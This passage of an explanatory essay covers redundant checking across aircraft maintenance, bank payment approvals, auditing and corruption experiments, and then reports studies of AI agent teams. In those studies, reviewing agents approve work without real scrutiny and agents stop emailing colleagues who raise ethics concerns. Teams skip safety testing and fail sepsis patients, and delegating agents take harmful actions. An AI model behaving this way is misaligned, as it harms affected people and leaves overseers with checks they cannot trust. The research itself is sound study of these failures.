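Deming's wider advice to improve the process fits the Daventry case better. The engine manual warned that a missing cover could cause engine failure, but the job cards didn't mention the warning or require anyone to sign for putting the covers back. A clearer card might have reminded both the fitter and the Controller.

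### Inspectors who look for flaws in metal

Bertović tested social loafing in a task much closer to factory inspection. Participants searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks, pores and other flaws. In the first experiment, some expected a second inspector to repeat their work, while others worked alone. Both groups found about the same share of the flaws.

In the second experiment, all participants inspected second and could see how well the first inspector had done. Those told that the first inspector was highly experienced did no worse than those told only that someone had already inspected the component. The first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, so both groups could see that many remained. Bertović suggests that one possible explanation is social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner.

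These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out loafing. As Cymek describes it, the first experiment measured how many flaws people found, not how hard they tried. The second experiment compared two groups of second inspectors, so both groups could have tried less hard than people working alone. The second experiment also can't show what happens when the first inspector finds nearly everything, which is when second inspectors have the most reason to relax.

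Mammography provides some evidence about repeated visual inspections. Cymek cites a study which found that pairs of radiologists detected marginally more cancers, but also raised slightly more false alarms, when the second radiologist didn't see the first one's result. Second readers may search less thoroughly once they know the first result, but anchoring on that result could produce the same pattern. The finding may not apply to factories, because radiologists know that a missed cancer could kill someone, while a factory inspector may see thousands of similar parts and never learn what became of the faulty ones.

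### When is a different check better than another look?

After the Daventry incident, the manufacturer tested an engine without its gearbox cover. Only a fine mist of oil came out when the starter motor turned the engine with the ignition off, but a large amount came out when the engine ran at idle, as the manual required. Running the engine at idle would therefore have revealed the mistake that the Controller missed on visual inspection.

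A test such as an engine run can find a mistake that two inspectors would both miss, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering which parts came off. If both inspectors have forgotten about a cover that was removed, they may overlook it however often they inspect the engine, but oil will still leak during the run.

But somebody has to be watching for the right sign. The Daventry pilots ran both engines while taxiing to the runway, and the oil gauges stayed steady until the pilots increased power for takeoff. A mechanic standing beside the engine would have been much more likely to notice the leak.

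A test can also miss faults that a person would find. On the same night, the Controller asked the first engineer which inspection plugs he had removed from one engine, and they found that one was still loose. It could have fallen out later and released a jet of hot gas. The AAIB pointed out that an engine run would not necessarily have revealed the loose plug.

Another visual inspection would probably have been better than a test at catching the door plug's missing bolts. The aircraft completed earlier flights without them, while the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch, so pressurising the cabin once in the factory would probably have shown nothing wrong. But until the interior panels went in, anyone who knew what to look for could have seen that the bolts were missing.

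The best second check therefore depends on the fault. EASA advises companies to combine independent inspection with functional tests or other checks where necessary, but these tests only help if people do them. In 1993, engineers at another airline replaced a wing flap on an Airbus and left out the functional check of the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing. On its next flight, the aircraft rolled to the right on takeoff, and the pilots had to hold the controls to the left until they landed 37 minutes later.

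Airlines can also limit the damage from a missed error by having different people work on each engine. By the time of the Daventry report, airlines had recorded nine cases of missing gearbox covers on this type of engine, two of which affected both engines. Forgetting both covers would be extremely rare if the two mistakes were unconnected, but it is much more likely when the same people work on both engines on the same night, with the same gap in their knowledge.

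British Midland responded by allowing this inspection on only one engine at a time for aircraft in service, and the aircraft had to fly at least once before staff inspected the other. During longer maintenance, staff could inspect both engines, but each then needed a duplicate inspection. American rules now restrict similar work on both engines of twin-engined aircraft that fly far from the nearest airport. If an airline can't avoid working on both engines in one visit, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and someone must then test the result on the ground.

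Engineers can also try to make mistakes less likely or less dangerous. After the first five cases of missing gearbox covers, the manufacturer introduced a cord that kept a removed cover hanging beside its hole. Four more cases followed, including the one at Daventry, where both covers had cords. We don't know how many engines had cords, so we can't tell whether they helped.

Redesigning the door plug may do more than inspecting it again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Boeing and Spirit were designing a backup that would hold the plug in place even without the bolts. This would protect passengers even if nobody inspected the plug. However, Sagan's argument about overcompensation suggests that workers who know about the backup may take less care with the bolts.

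## Does the four-eyes principle stop errors and fraud in banks and audits?

Under the four-eyes principle, a second person must approve an action before it takes effect. The second inspector in an aircraft hangar is there to catch honest mistakes, while banks also want the second person to stop theft. There are good reasons to expect the principle to work better against a lone thief than against mistakes, but experiments suggest it can fail badly if the two people share the profits of cheating.

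### How a bank approves a payment

Suppose a company asks its bank to send $12,500 to a supplier. One employee, the maker, types the amount and the supplier's account number into the payment system, which holds the payment. A second employee, the checker, compares the entry with the company's request and either releases the payment or sends it back. The software doesn't let makers release their own entries. Some banks add a third person for large or unusual payments.

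The four-eyes check is normally unblinded, meaning the checker sees what the maker typed. Some systems instead have the checker type the amount again without seeing the first entry, and release the payment only if the two entries match.

The check has to come before the money leaves. Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's network for large transfers, and the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for American bank examiners, describes payments over it as immediate, final and irrevocable.

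Banks also use segregation of duties, splitting the steps of a transaction so that no one can complete it alone. FDIC examiners check that different people set up access to the payment system, enter payments and approve them. Someone who could do all three could create an account for a fictitious colleague and use it to approve their own payments. *Operational risk* (2026), by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warns that people with conflicting duties may be able to hide losses and errors unless a second person is involved. It also advises banks to make staff take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. A fraud that needs constant covering up may be discovered when someone else does the job.

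A second approver can deter theft without being especially attentive. Suppose a checker properly reads only one payment in five, so she misses 80% of honest mistakes. A thief who needs ten false payments would get all ten past her only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and being caught once could send him to prison. That risk doesn't deter honest mistakes, because people don't know they are making them.

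This protection disappears if the thief knows which payments the checker never reads. If she approves everything without looking, he doesn't need an accomplice. Splitting up the work can still help. If one employee handles cash and another records what customers have paid, their totals won't match when the first one steals, even though neither is assigned to check the other.

### Three people approve a $900 million mistake

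On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent them about $900 million, mostly its own money, paying off a loan that was not due for another three years. The appeals court's opinion, *In Re: Citibank* (2022), draws on the trial court's findings to describe in unusual detail how the approval failed.

The easiest way to make the interest payment in Citibank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal "wash account". This meant entering the wash account in three fields. The contractor in India who entered the payment filled in only one of them. A colleague checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing that the principal was going to the wash account.

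The trial court found that all three people believed one field was enough. The bank's instructions required all three fields. The screen showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

These findings point to a shared blind spot more than to loafing. The manager rightly asked where the principal would go, but got the wrong answer. Because all three people held the same false belief, together they were no more likely to catch the error than one of them alone, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

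Loafing may still have played a part. Any of the three could have looked up the instructions, and each may have felt less need to because two others were involved. But the court had to decide who owned the money, so it did not need to judge how hard the three had tried.

Staff noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The trial judge let them keep it, partly because it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that such a bank had made this kind of mistake. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2022. The lenders trusted the bank much as the Daventry engineer trusted the signature in the aircraft's log. A reputation for careful checking can make people outside an organisation less suspicious too.

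### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, reported that an employee had entered the payment on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted. A second official, assigned to check the payment before the bank processed it the next day, also missed the error.

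Nobody needed special training to see this mistake, since $81 trillion is nearly three times what the American economy produces in a year. Inattention is a more likely explanation here than in the Revlon case. The published accounts don't show whether the checker trusted the maker, looked only at the account number, or had grown careless after approving many correct payments.

A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Checking balances differs from rereading the payment because a wrong total can reveal an error even if everyone who read the entry thought it looked right. Similarly, an engine run can reveal a missing cover that two inspectors overlooked. The FDIC advises comparing payments with records from a separate system, since records from the same system may contain the same errors.

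Checking balances may miss small errors, because an extra $8,100 is easier to overlook in a bank's accounts than an extra $81 trillion. The check also usually comes after the payment. Citigroup could reverse the $81 trillion credit because the money was still inside the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). In the Revlon case, staff discovered the error after the lenders had received the money.

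According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, the bank said that a payment this large would not have gone through anyway. That is plausible, because Fedwire, for example, accepts no single payment of $1 billion or more. Such a limit works even when staff are tired, but it would not have stopped the Revlon transfers, which totaled less than $1 billion.

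### Do two officials refuse more bribes than one?

Everyone involved in Citigroup's two mistakes presumably wanted to make the right payment, but the four-eyes principle is also meant to help when one of the two people is dishonest, because the other can refuse to go along. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich and found that adding a second official made corruption more common.

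In the simplest version of the game, one participant could send an official a bribe of up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. If the official rejected it, most of the money went to the public. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or return the favour. Returning it took 4 points from the official and 24 from the public, and gave the briber 16. The public was either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so officials who returned favours could hope for more bribes.

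In other groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. The corrupt deal failed unless both supported it in the end.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. If each member of a pair had gone along 25% of the time, independently of the other, pairs would have completed only about 6%.

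One reason is that officials who objected often gave way. When the bribe was not split, the two officials initially disagreed in 32% of transactions, and 73% of those disagreements still ended in a corrupt deal. When it was split, they disagreed in 39%, and 53% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. More than half of the statements they exchanged were about earning more from bribes over time, while 12% mentioned the harm to others.

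Persuasion explains only part of the difference, because officials in pairs were more corrupt than lone officials even before they had seen each other's choice. Both initially chose the corrupt option in 22% to 24% of transactions. If we add half of the cases where they disagreed, each official in a pair initially chose corruption about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for lone officials. Officials in pairs may have felt less responsible, or learned from their partner in earlier rounds. Bribers also offered pairs somewhat more, especially when the officials had to split the money.

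### How persuasive does a dishonest colleague have to be?

A simple model shows when a second approver stops being useful against corruption. Let *p* be the chance that any one employee is dishonest, and *q* the chance that a dishonest employee can win over an honest colleague. Both members of a pair are dishonest with probability *p*², and exactly one is with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the pair ends up corrupt is therefore

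*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

This equals *p*, the risk with a single employee, when *q* is one half, however common dishonesty is. If 1% of employees are dishonest and they never persuade an honest colleague, requiring two approvals cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If they succeed a tenth of the time, the risk is about 1 in 480. If they succeed more than half the time, requiring two approvals is riskier than requiring one, because a pair is almost twice as likely to include a dishonest person. Schikora's participants gave way in more than half of their disagreements.

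Bank employees should be harder to talk into wrongdoing than Schikora's participants, who were playing for small sums with no risk of detection. An official who objected couldn't report the other. The experimenter also gave each official a partner, while a real thief has to find an accomplice, and asking the wrong colleague could end the scheme.

Other experiments had mixed results. In one, requiring potential bribers to decide in pairs made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. A student experiment, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), found that letting officials communicate had no significant effect, which casts a little doubt on how much the messages in Munich mattered. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* includes the principle among six examples in its discussion of anti-corruption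 measures that critics call costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

### Why cheating is easier with a partner

People may find it easier to excuse a dishonest act that also benefits someone else. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported the result. In the main version, if the two reports matched, each person received that number of euros, and nothing otherwise. Each pair played 20 rounds.

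| Arrangement | Rounds with matching reports |
|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 17% |
| One person reports both rolls | 55% |
| Two people, both paid the matching number | 82% |
| Two people, the second paid €1 for any match | 61% |
| Two people, the second paid €1 whatever happens | 42% |

Pairs who shared the profits lied much more than people working alone. Some participants seem to have treated a partner's obvious lie as permission. In the five pairs where the first person reported a six every time, the second person reported a match every time. The second person did so in only 5 of the other 15 pairs. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people feel torn between honesty and cooperation, and that lying feels like cooperating when a partner stands to gain.

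In a dice game, pairs reported fewer matches than people working alone when the second person had nothing to gain. This suggests that a bank should not let an approver's bonus depend on the deals he approves. The evidence is indirect because the second person couldn't see the first person's die and had no duty to check anything. Paying the first person a fixed amount reduced lying about as much, so removing either partner's stake seems to help.

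*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, confirmed that people often lie together. But the researchers report in Scientific American that groups took only 35.6% of the extra profit available from lying. They also found that dishonesty spreads between partners and grows over repeated rounds. Two employees who approve each other's work every day for years may therefore be a greater risk than two who rarely work together.

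### Two audit firms or two partners

Auditors examine a company's accounts for both errors and fraud. In a joint audit, two firms share the work and sign a single opinion. France requires this for companies that publish accounts for a whole group. The two firms usually divide the accounts between them and review each other's part, so a firm that does its own part badly can't count on the other to repeat all of it.

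Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled auditors' incentives in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* and concluded that a large firm paired with a small one can produce less precise evidence than the large firm alone, because the firms free-ride on each other. Cheng's model of self-interested checkers follows the same logic.

Evidence from real audits doesn't clearly show whether joint audits, which use two auditors, improve or reduce quality. Researchers rarely know how many errors the auditors missed, so they often look for profits that a company's cash flow and circumstances don't explain, which may be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012) found fewer such signs in Swedish companies that chose to have joint audits. But companies that choose to pay for two auditors may already have had more reliable accounts. A review by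 Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), *Joint Audit*, found limited support for the claim that joint audits improve quality, and some evidence that they cost more. Denmark stopped requiring them in 2005.

More commonly, a second partner from the same firm reviews an audit before the firm issues its opinion. In the United States, this reviewer questions the audit team about its main judgements and reads selected documents, but doesn't repeat the audit. The reviewer knows the team's conclusions and may never learn of evidence the team failed to collect. Because the reviewer has the same training and employer as the team, they are more likely to miss the same problems. The reviewer may also hesitate to overrule a fellow partner.

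The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, reported in 2013 that second partners had approved many audits with serious deficiencies they should have noticed. The reviews therefore often fail, but inspections cannot show how often they succeed, because when a second partner spots a problem, the team can fix it before issuing its opinion, and inspectors then find a sound audit. Inspections also cannot show whether audit teams work less carefully because they expect a review. Rules that make individual partners publicly identifiable are meant to discourage this.

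### The mistakes that nobody hears about

The same problem affects almost everything the public knows about approvals in banks. Suppose staff enter 1,000 wrong payments a year, and a good checker would stop 950 of them while a bad one would stop 50. Either way, two people have approved every wrong payment that leaves the bank, so a newspaper reader would see the same story of two people missing an obvious error. The Citigroup cases, like accident reports, therefore can't show how often a second check works.

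Even large failures can stay hidden if the bank recovers the money. The public learned of the $81 trillion credit ten months later, when the *Financial Times* obtained an internal account of it. Gandel and Franklin also reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, and that banks don't have to report such events to regulators. Those figures count payments that the bank processed wrongly and then recovered, so they leave out any that a checker sent back before processing.

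Banks could measure much of this themselves, because their payment systems can log every entry that a checker rejects. Many banks require a second approval only above a certain amount, so they could test whether makers relax by comparing mistakes in payments just below and just above that amount. These payments should be about equally difficult to enter. If makers made more mistakes just above the threshold, where they know a checker will follow, that would be good evidence of social loafing.

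## What changes when a checker is a machine?

Banks already leave some checks to software, such as the limit on the size of a single payment. Such software runs the same check whether or not a person will check after it. If the person can only add to what the software finds, the two together will find at least as much as the software alone, but they may find less than the person would have found alone. Suppose someone who normally finds 70% of faults drops to 45% because she trusts a program that finds only 40%. If their misses are independent, together they find 67%.

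AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, edit files and send messages, are less predictable. Their behaviour depends on their instructions, including any about other agents. In several recent experiments, teams of agents left out checks that the same model made when it worked alone.

### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Participants sharpened the pictures piece by piece with the mouse, as in Cymek's later image search. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected each board, and they saw the marks it had supposedly made to show defects. They had watched the arm move a webcam over some boards, but the arm inspected nothing, and the researchers had scripted the marks. The marks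 showed every defect in the first 240 pictures but left out five in the last 80.

People who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, spent about the same time and rated their effort about equally high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. This resembles the "looking without seeing" that Dismukes and Berman described in pilots. If this explanation is right, logging where people look, and for how long, can miss a loss of effort.

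The evidence is suggestive at best. Judging by the published statistics, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted its direction. Also, by the time the robot began to miss defects, people working alone had found dozens themselves, while those following the robot had never found one that it had missed. The people following the robot may have stopped expecting unmarked defects because these were so rare, which could happen even without a partner.

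The experiment also had no group that worked after a human inspector, so it can't show whether people rely more on machines than on colleagues. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people put cotton balls into gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. They filled about the same number of bags in each case, but those working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

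Despite the lapse, the robot and a person together found 98% of the circuit-board defects, compared with about 80% for a person alone. But only about half as many defects would have escaped if the people checking after the robot had been as good at finding what it missed as people working alone.

### Can a machine be too good?

People have more reason to relax as the machine gets better. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's 2022 study of recruiters, models this. A program estimates the chance that a job candidate is good enough. The recruiter can accept the more likely answer or put in effort to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts *C* from that, the recruiter should investigate only when the chance that the program is wrong about this candidate is greater than *C*. A better program leaves less doubt about most candidates, so the recruiter investigates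 fewer of them.

For example, suppose that half the candidates are good enough and *C* is 0.1. If the program is right 75% of the time, the model's recruiter relies on it for 20% of candidates and gets 99.0% of all decisions right. If the program is right 85% of the time, the recruiter relies on it for 51% and gets 98.4% right. The recruiter is better off because the saving in effort outweighs the extra mistakes, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off. Accuracy rises again as the program approaches perfection. If it is right 99% of the time, the recruiter gets 99.8% of decisions right while investigating almost nobody.

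Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without a program or with one that was right 100%, about 85%, or about 75% of the time, and those with a program knew how accurate it was.

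Recruiters with the 75% program did slightly better than those with the 85% program, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that also took their confidence into account. Recruiters with the 75% program also spent more time on each application than any other group, including the recruiters with no program. This resembles social compensation. The benefit came mainly from experienced recruiters.

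The results fit the model less well than they first appear to. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published regressions that recruiters made 72.3% of decisions correctly with no program, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. If recruiters had always followed the better program, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so they must have wrongly overruled it for at least one candidate in ten. The model can't produce this result, because it assumes a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer.

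Collins also pointed out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better program had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", for instance, and this wording may have affected how hard people worked. He doubted that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but thought the differences in time and effort were more likely to reappear.

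### Reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, radiologists using AI software have done better than pairs of radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that the radiologists could see. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

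Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings and were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures imply that AI-supported screening found nearly 30% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates how many misses the software prevented.

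The trial compared two ways of organising the work and didn't measure how hard the radiologists tried. They may have looked less carefully at mammograms that the software had rated as low-risk. If they did, the software and the extra attention to high-risk images more than made up for it. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, so the second human reading of most mammograms was evidently not the best use of their time.

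### Do AI agents neglect shared duties?

An AI agent doesn't get tired or bored, so loafing by an agent can only mean checking less in a team than when working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. Teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 model did better than single agents on the business goals but followed the company's ethical guidelines less closely.

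In the software teams, where one agent had to approve another's work, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve without looking for conflicts with their own part of the program. In one case, an agent building a news recommender proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the inconsistency. In the consulting teams, agents that raised ethical concerns stopped receiving emails from the others.

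Shen and colleagues think a reviewer's presence may make agents check their own work less carefully. In their transcripts, reviewers approve work too easily. But to test whether the other agents also become less careful, researchers would have to compare how those agents check their own work with and without a reviewer.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in more detail with five Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but discharging a patient with sepsis was fatal. Their instructions were to build a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

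Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14. Because no program could treat all 28 within budget, the agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients. In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The coding agents couldn't message one another, but they shared a folder of files.

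The team's program usually caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The next table shows the difference for each model, along with results from a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The "gain" columns show how much the team improved after the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and one agent became the "safety lead", responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. All figures are in percentage points.

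| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | Sepsis: gain from safety lead alone | Sepsis: gain from lead and document | News: team's shortfall | News: gain from lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 | 17 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 | 3 | 4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest shortfall on sepsis and the smallest on news. A model's solo results, or even a team's results on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task. The 84-point gain also implies that ordinary Mythos teams' programs caught at most about 16% of sepsis cases.

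### Why didn't reviewers help?

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of redundant check. In some teams each coding agent had its own reviewer, in others the coding agents reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everything. A coding agent couldn't finish its part until the reviewer approved it. They also tried each arrangement with reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

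On sepsis, a group chat brought Mythos teams most of the way back to the single agent's level and Opus 4.7 teams almost halfway, but it didn't help Opus 4.6 teams.

Naming a safety lead worked better, and combining the lead with the safety document worked most reliably. For sepsis, the combination brought all five models into the researchers' target range, which was based on the results of single agents with and without a safety reminder. The combination also worked on consulting proposals, where an independent "ethics lead" replaced the safety lead. Teams of Opus 4.1 with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

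To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program on real data, observed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. On average across the five models, an agent observed such harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they discovered. Some agents said a colleague should fix the problem, some argued it didn't need fixing, and others just carried on.

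The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the shortfall these lapses explained. If single agents do better only because they test the program and fix what they find, then teams that do the same should score about as well. In a statistical comparison of 1,054 runs, the single agent's advantage should therefore shrink once the analysis takes testing, discovery and fixing into account. It shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9:

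| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team, in points | Advantage left after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead therefore seems to work largely by getting some agent to test the whole program and repair it. The document had almost no effect on testing or discovery, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made agents more cautious when they wrote their own parts.

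These percentages are less certain than the gains. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in safety. They didn't randomly assign testing or fixing, so something else about a run could have led to both more testing and a better program. The model that read the transcripts was also given each program's results. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation, but the results could still have influenced which evidence it found.

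On the news task, the same analysis explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that could be due to chance. An agent observed harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs, and in none of those with Mythos Preview. The safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, but the lead and the document together recovered about two-thirds of the shortfall.

Dividing up the work may explain more of the shortfall on the news task. When Shen and colleagues gave a similar task to Opus 4.1, most single agents combined a language model with fixed rules, such as excluding sensational headlines. Teams almost always left such rules out. An agent with a narrow assignment may leave out a safeguard that its instructions don't mention, even if it follows them fully.

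### Is this diffusion of responsibility?

Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, but note that the agents were staying within their assigned tasks. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work without permission could cause other problems. If nobody was assigned to test the complete program, the failure resembles the Black Hawk shootdown, which resulted more from badly assigned duties than from people relying on one another.

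In one of the less successful arrangements, the researchers told all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. If the gap on sepsis had existed only because no agent had that responsibility, this should have closed it. It didn't reliably do so, whereas giving the responsibility to one agent usually did. This is the study's best evidence that sharing the duty weakened it.

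Timing could also explain the result. The agents worked simultaneously, so one that finished early may have had no complete program to test. A safety lead responsible for the final system had a clearer reason to wait. Comparing eight responsible agents with one, all starting after the program is complete, would help settle the question.

Responsibility can also weaken when one agent passes work to another. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six leading models in pairs and found that most were more likely to take harmful actions when one agent delegated to the other. The delegating agent behaved as if it was no longer liable once it had passed on the task, and the second agent followed instructions it would have refused from a user. Reminding the delegating agent that it was still accountable was not enough to prevent this.

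### Agreeing with colleagues who are wrong

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested whether the mere mention of other agents changes a model's answers. They gave three models problems to solve and told them what up to five other AI models had supposedly concluded. The conclusion was always wrong, and the other models took no part in the experiment.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected however many colleagues the researchers mentioned. When they mentioned two colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems and from 98% to 9% on another. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 59%. In one case, reversing the order in which the researchers listed two colleagues raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

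Shehata and Li call this "cognitive loafing", but much of it looks more like deference. In one set of runs, the model's written reasoning was correct 68% of the time, but its final answer was correct only 23% of the time. The model often reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer, like a nurse who notices a wrong dose but says nothing. A model can also score well on this test by ignoring its colleagues completely, which would be a bad strategy if they were usually right.

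Resisting a wrong colleague doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. Sonnet 4.6 passed this test perfectly and had almost no shortfall on the sepsis task, but it fell 14 points short on the news task.

### Can several agents be responsible at once?

Computer scientists who study shared responsibility mathematically usually count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed that the outcome wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of two factories on a river where the fish die only if both factories pollute it. If both do, each could have prevented the deaths, so both are responsible, which the paper calls diffusion of responsibility.

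The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, in which nobody could have guaranteed a better result. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible under this definition.

A redundant check in which either person can stop a faulty item has the same structure as the two factories. If both checkers could have spotted the fault, both are responsible when it gets through. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that only an "elected dictatorship", which selects one agent to make the whole decision, rules out diffusion in the kind of procedure they studied. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ruling out responsibility gaps.

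Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat having several responsible agents as an advantage. They say a procedure has "*k*-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With 2-oversight, one faulty agent can't cause harm unless another also fails to prevent it.

In one example, six factories take turns dumping one load of waste each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach only two of the lakes, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. The first agent can protect the fish by putting one load in each lake. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way. If any fish die, each agent could have prevented it.

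Mohsen and Naumov proved that if a procedure can have *k*-oversight, *k* agents are enough to provide it. They also found an efficient way to assign decisions to those agents. Their method starts from a complete map of the possible decisions, which can be enormous. Jiang and Naumov showed that when the rules are given instead as a compact formula, checking for gaps or diffusion is too hard to do efficiently in general, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order.

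These proofs concern what agents can prevent. They don't predict whether agents will do so, which is what Srinivasan and colleagues measured. A team could meet the formal definition of 8-oversight and still release a dangerous program if each of the eight agents leaves the final test to the others.

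## Which remedies restore vigilance?

Naming one safety lead helped teams of AI agents, and employers have tried similar ways to stop people from leaving a check to others. They measure each person's work, make people answer for it, assign one reviewer by name, publish the name, or plant faults to see who finds them. Experiments most clearly support measuring each person's work. Field studies also provide evidence that naming a reviewer speeds up reviews and that planted faults can show which checkers are good, but none shows directly that a remedy made checkers find more real faults.

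### Measuring each person's work

In 1981 Williams, Harkins and Latané repeated the shouting experiments but led some students to believe that the equipment could measure each voice separately, even in a group. These students shouted about as hard in groups as alone. Students who believed nobody could ever single out their voice made less effort even when they shouted alone. Anonymity seems to have caused much of the loafing in the earlier experiments. The result also suggests that a lone checker may make less effort if nobody can trace the work to them.

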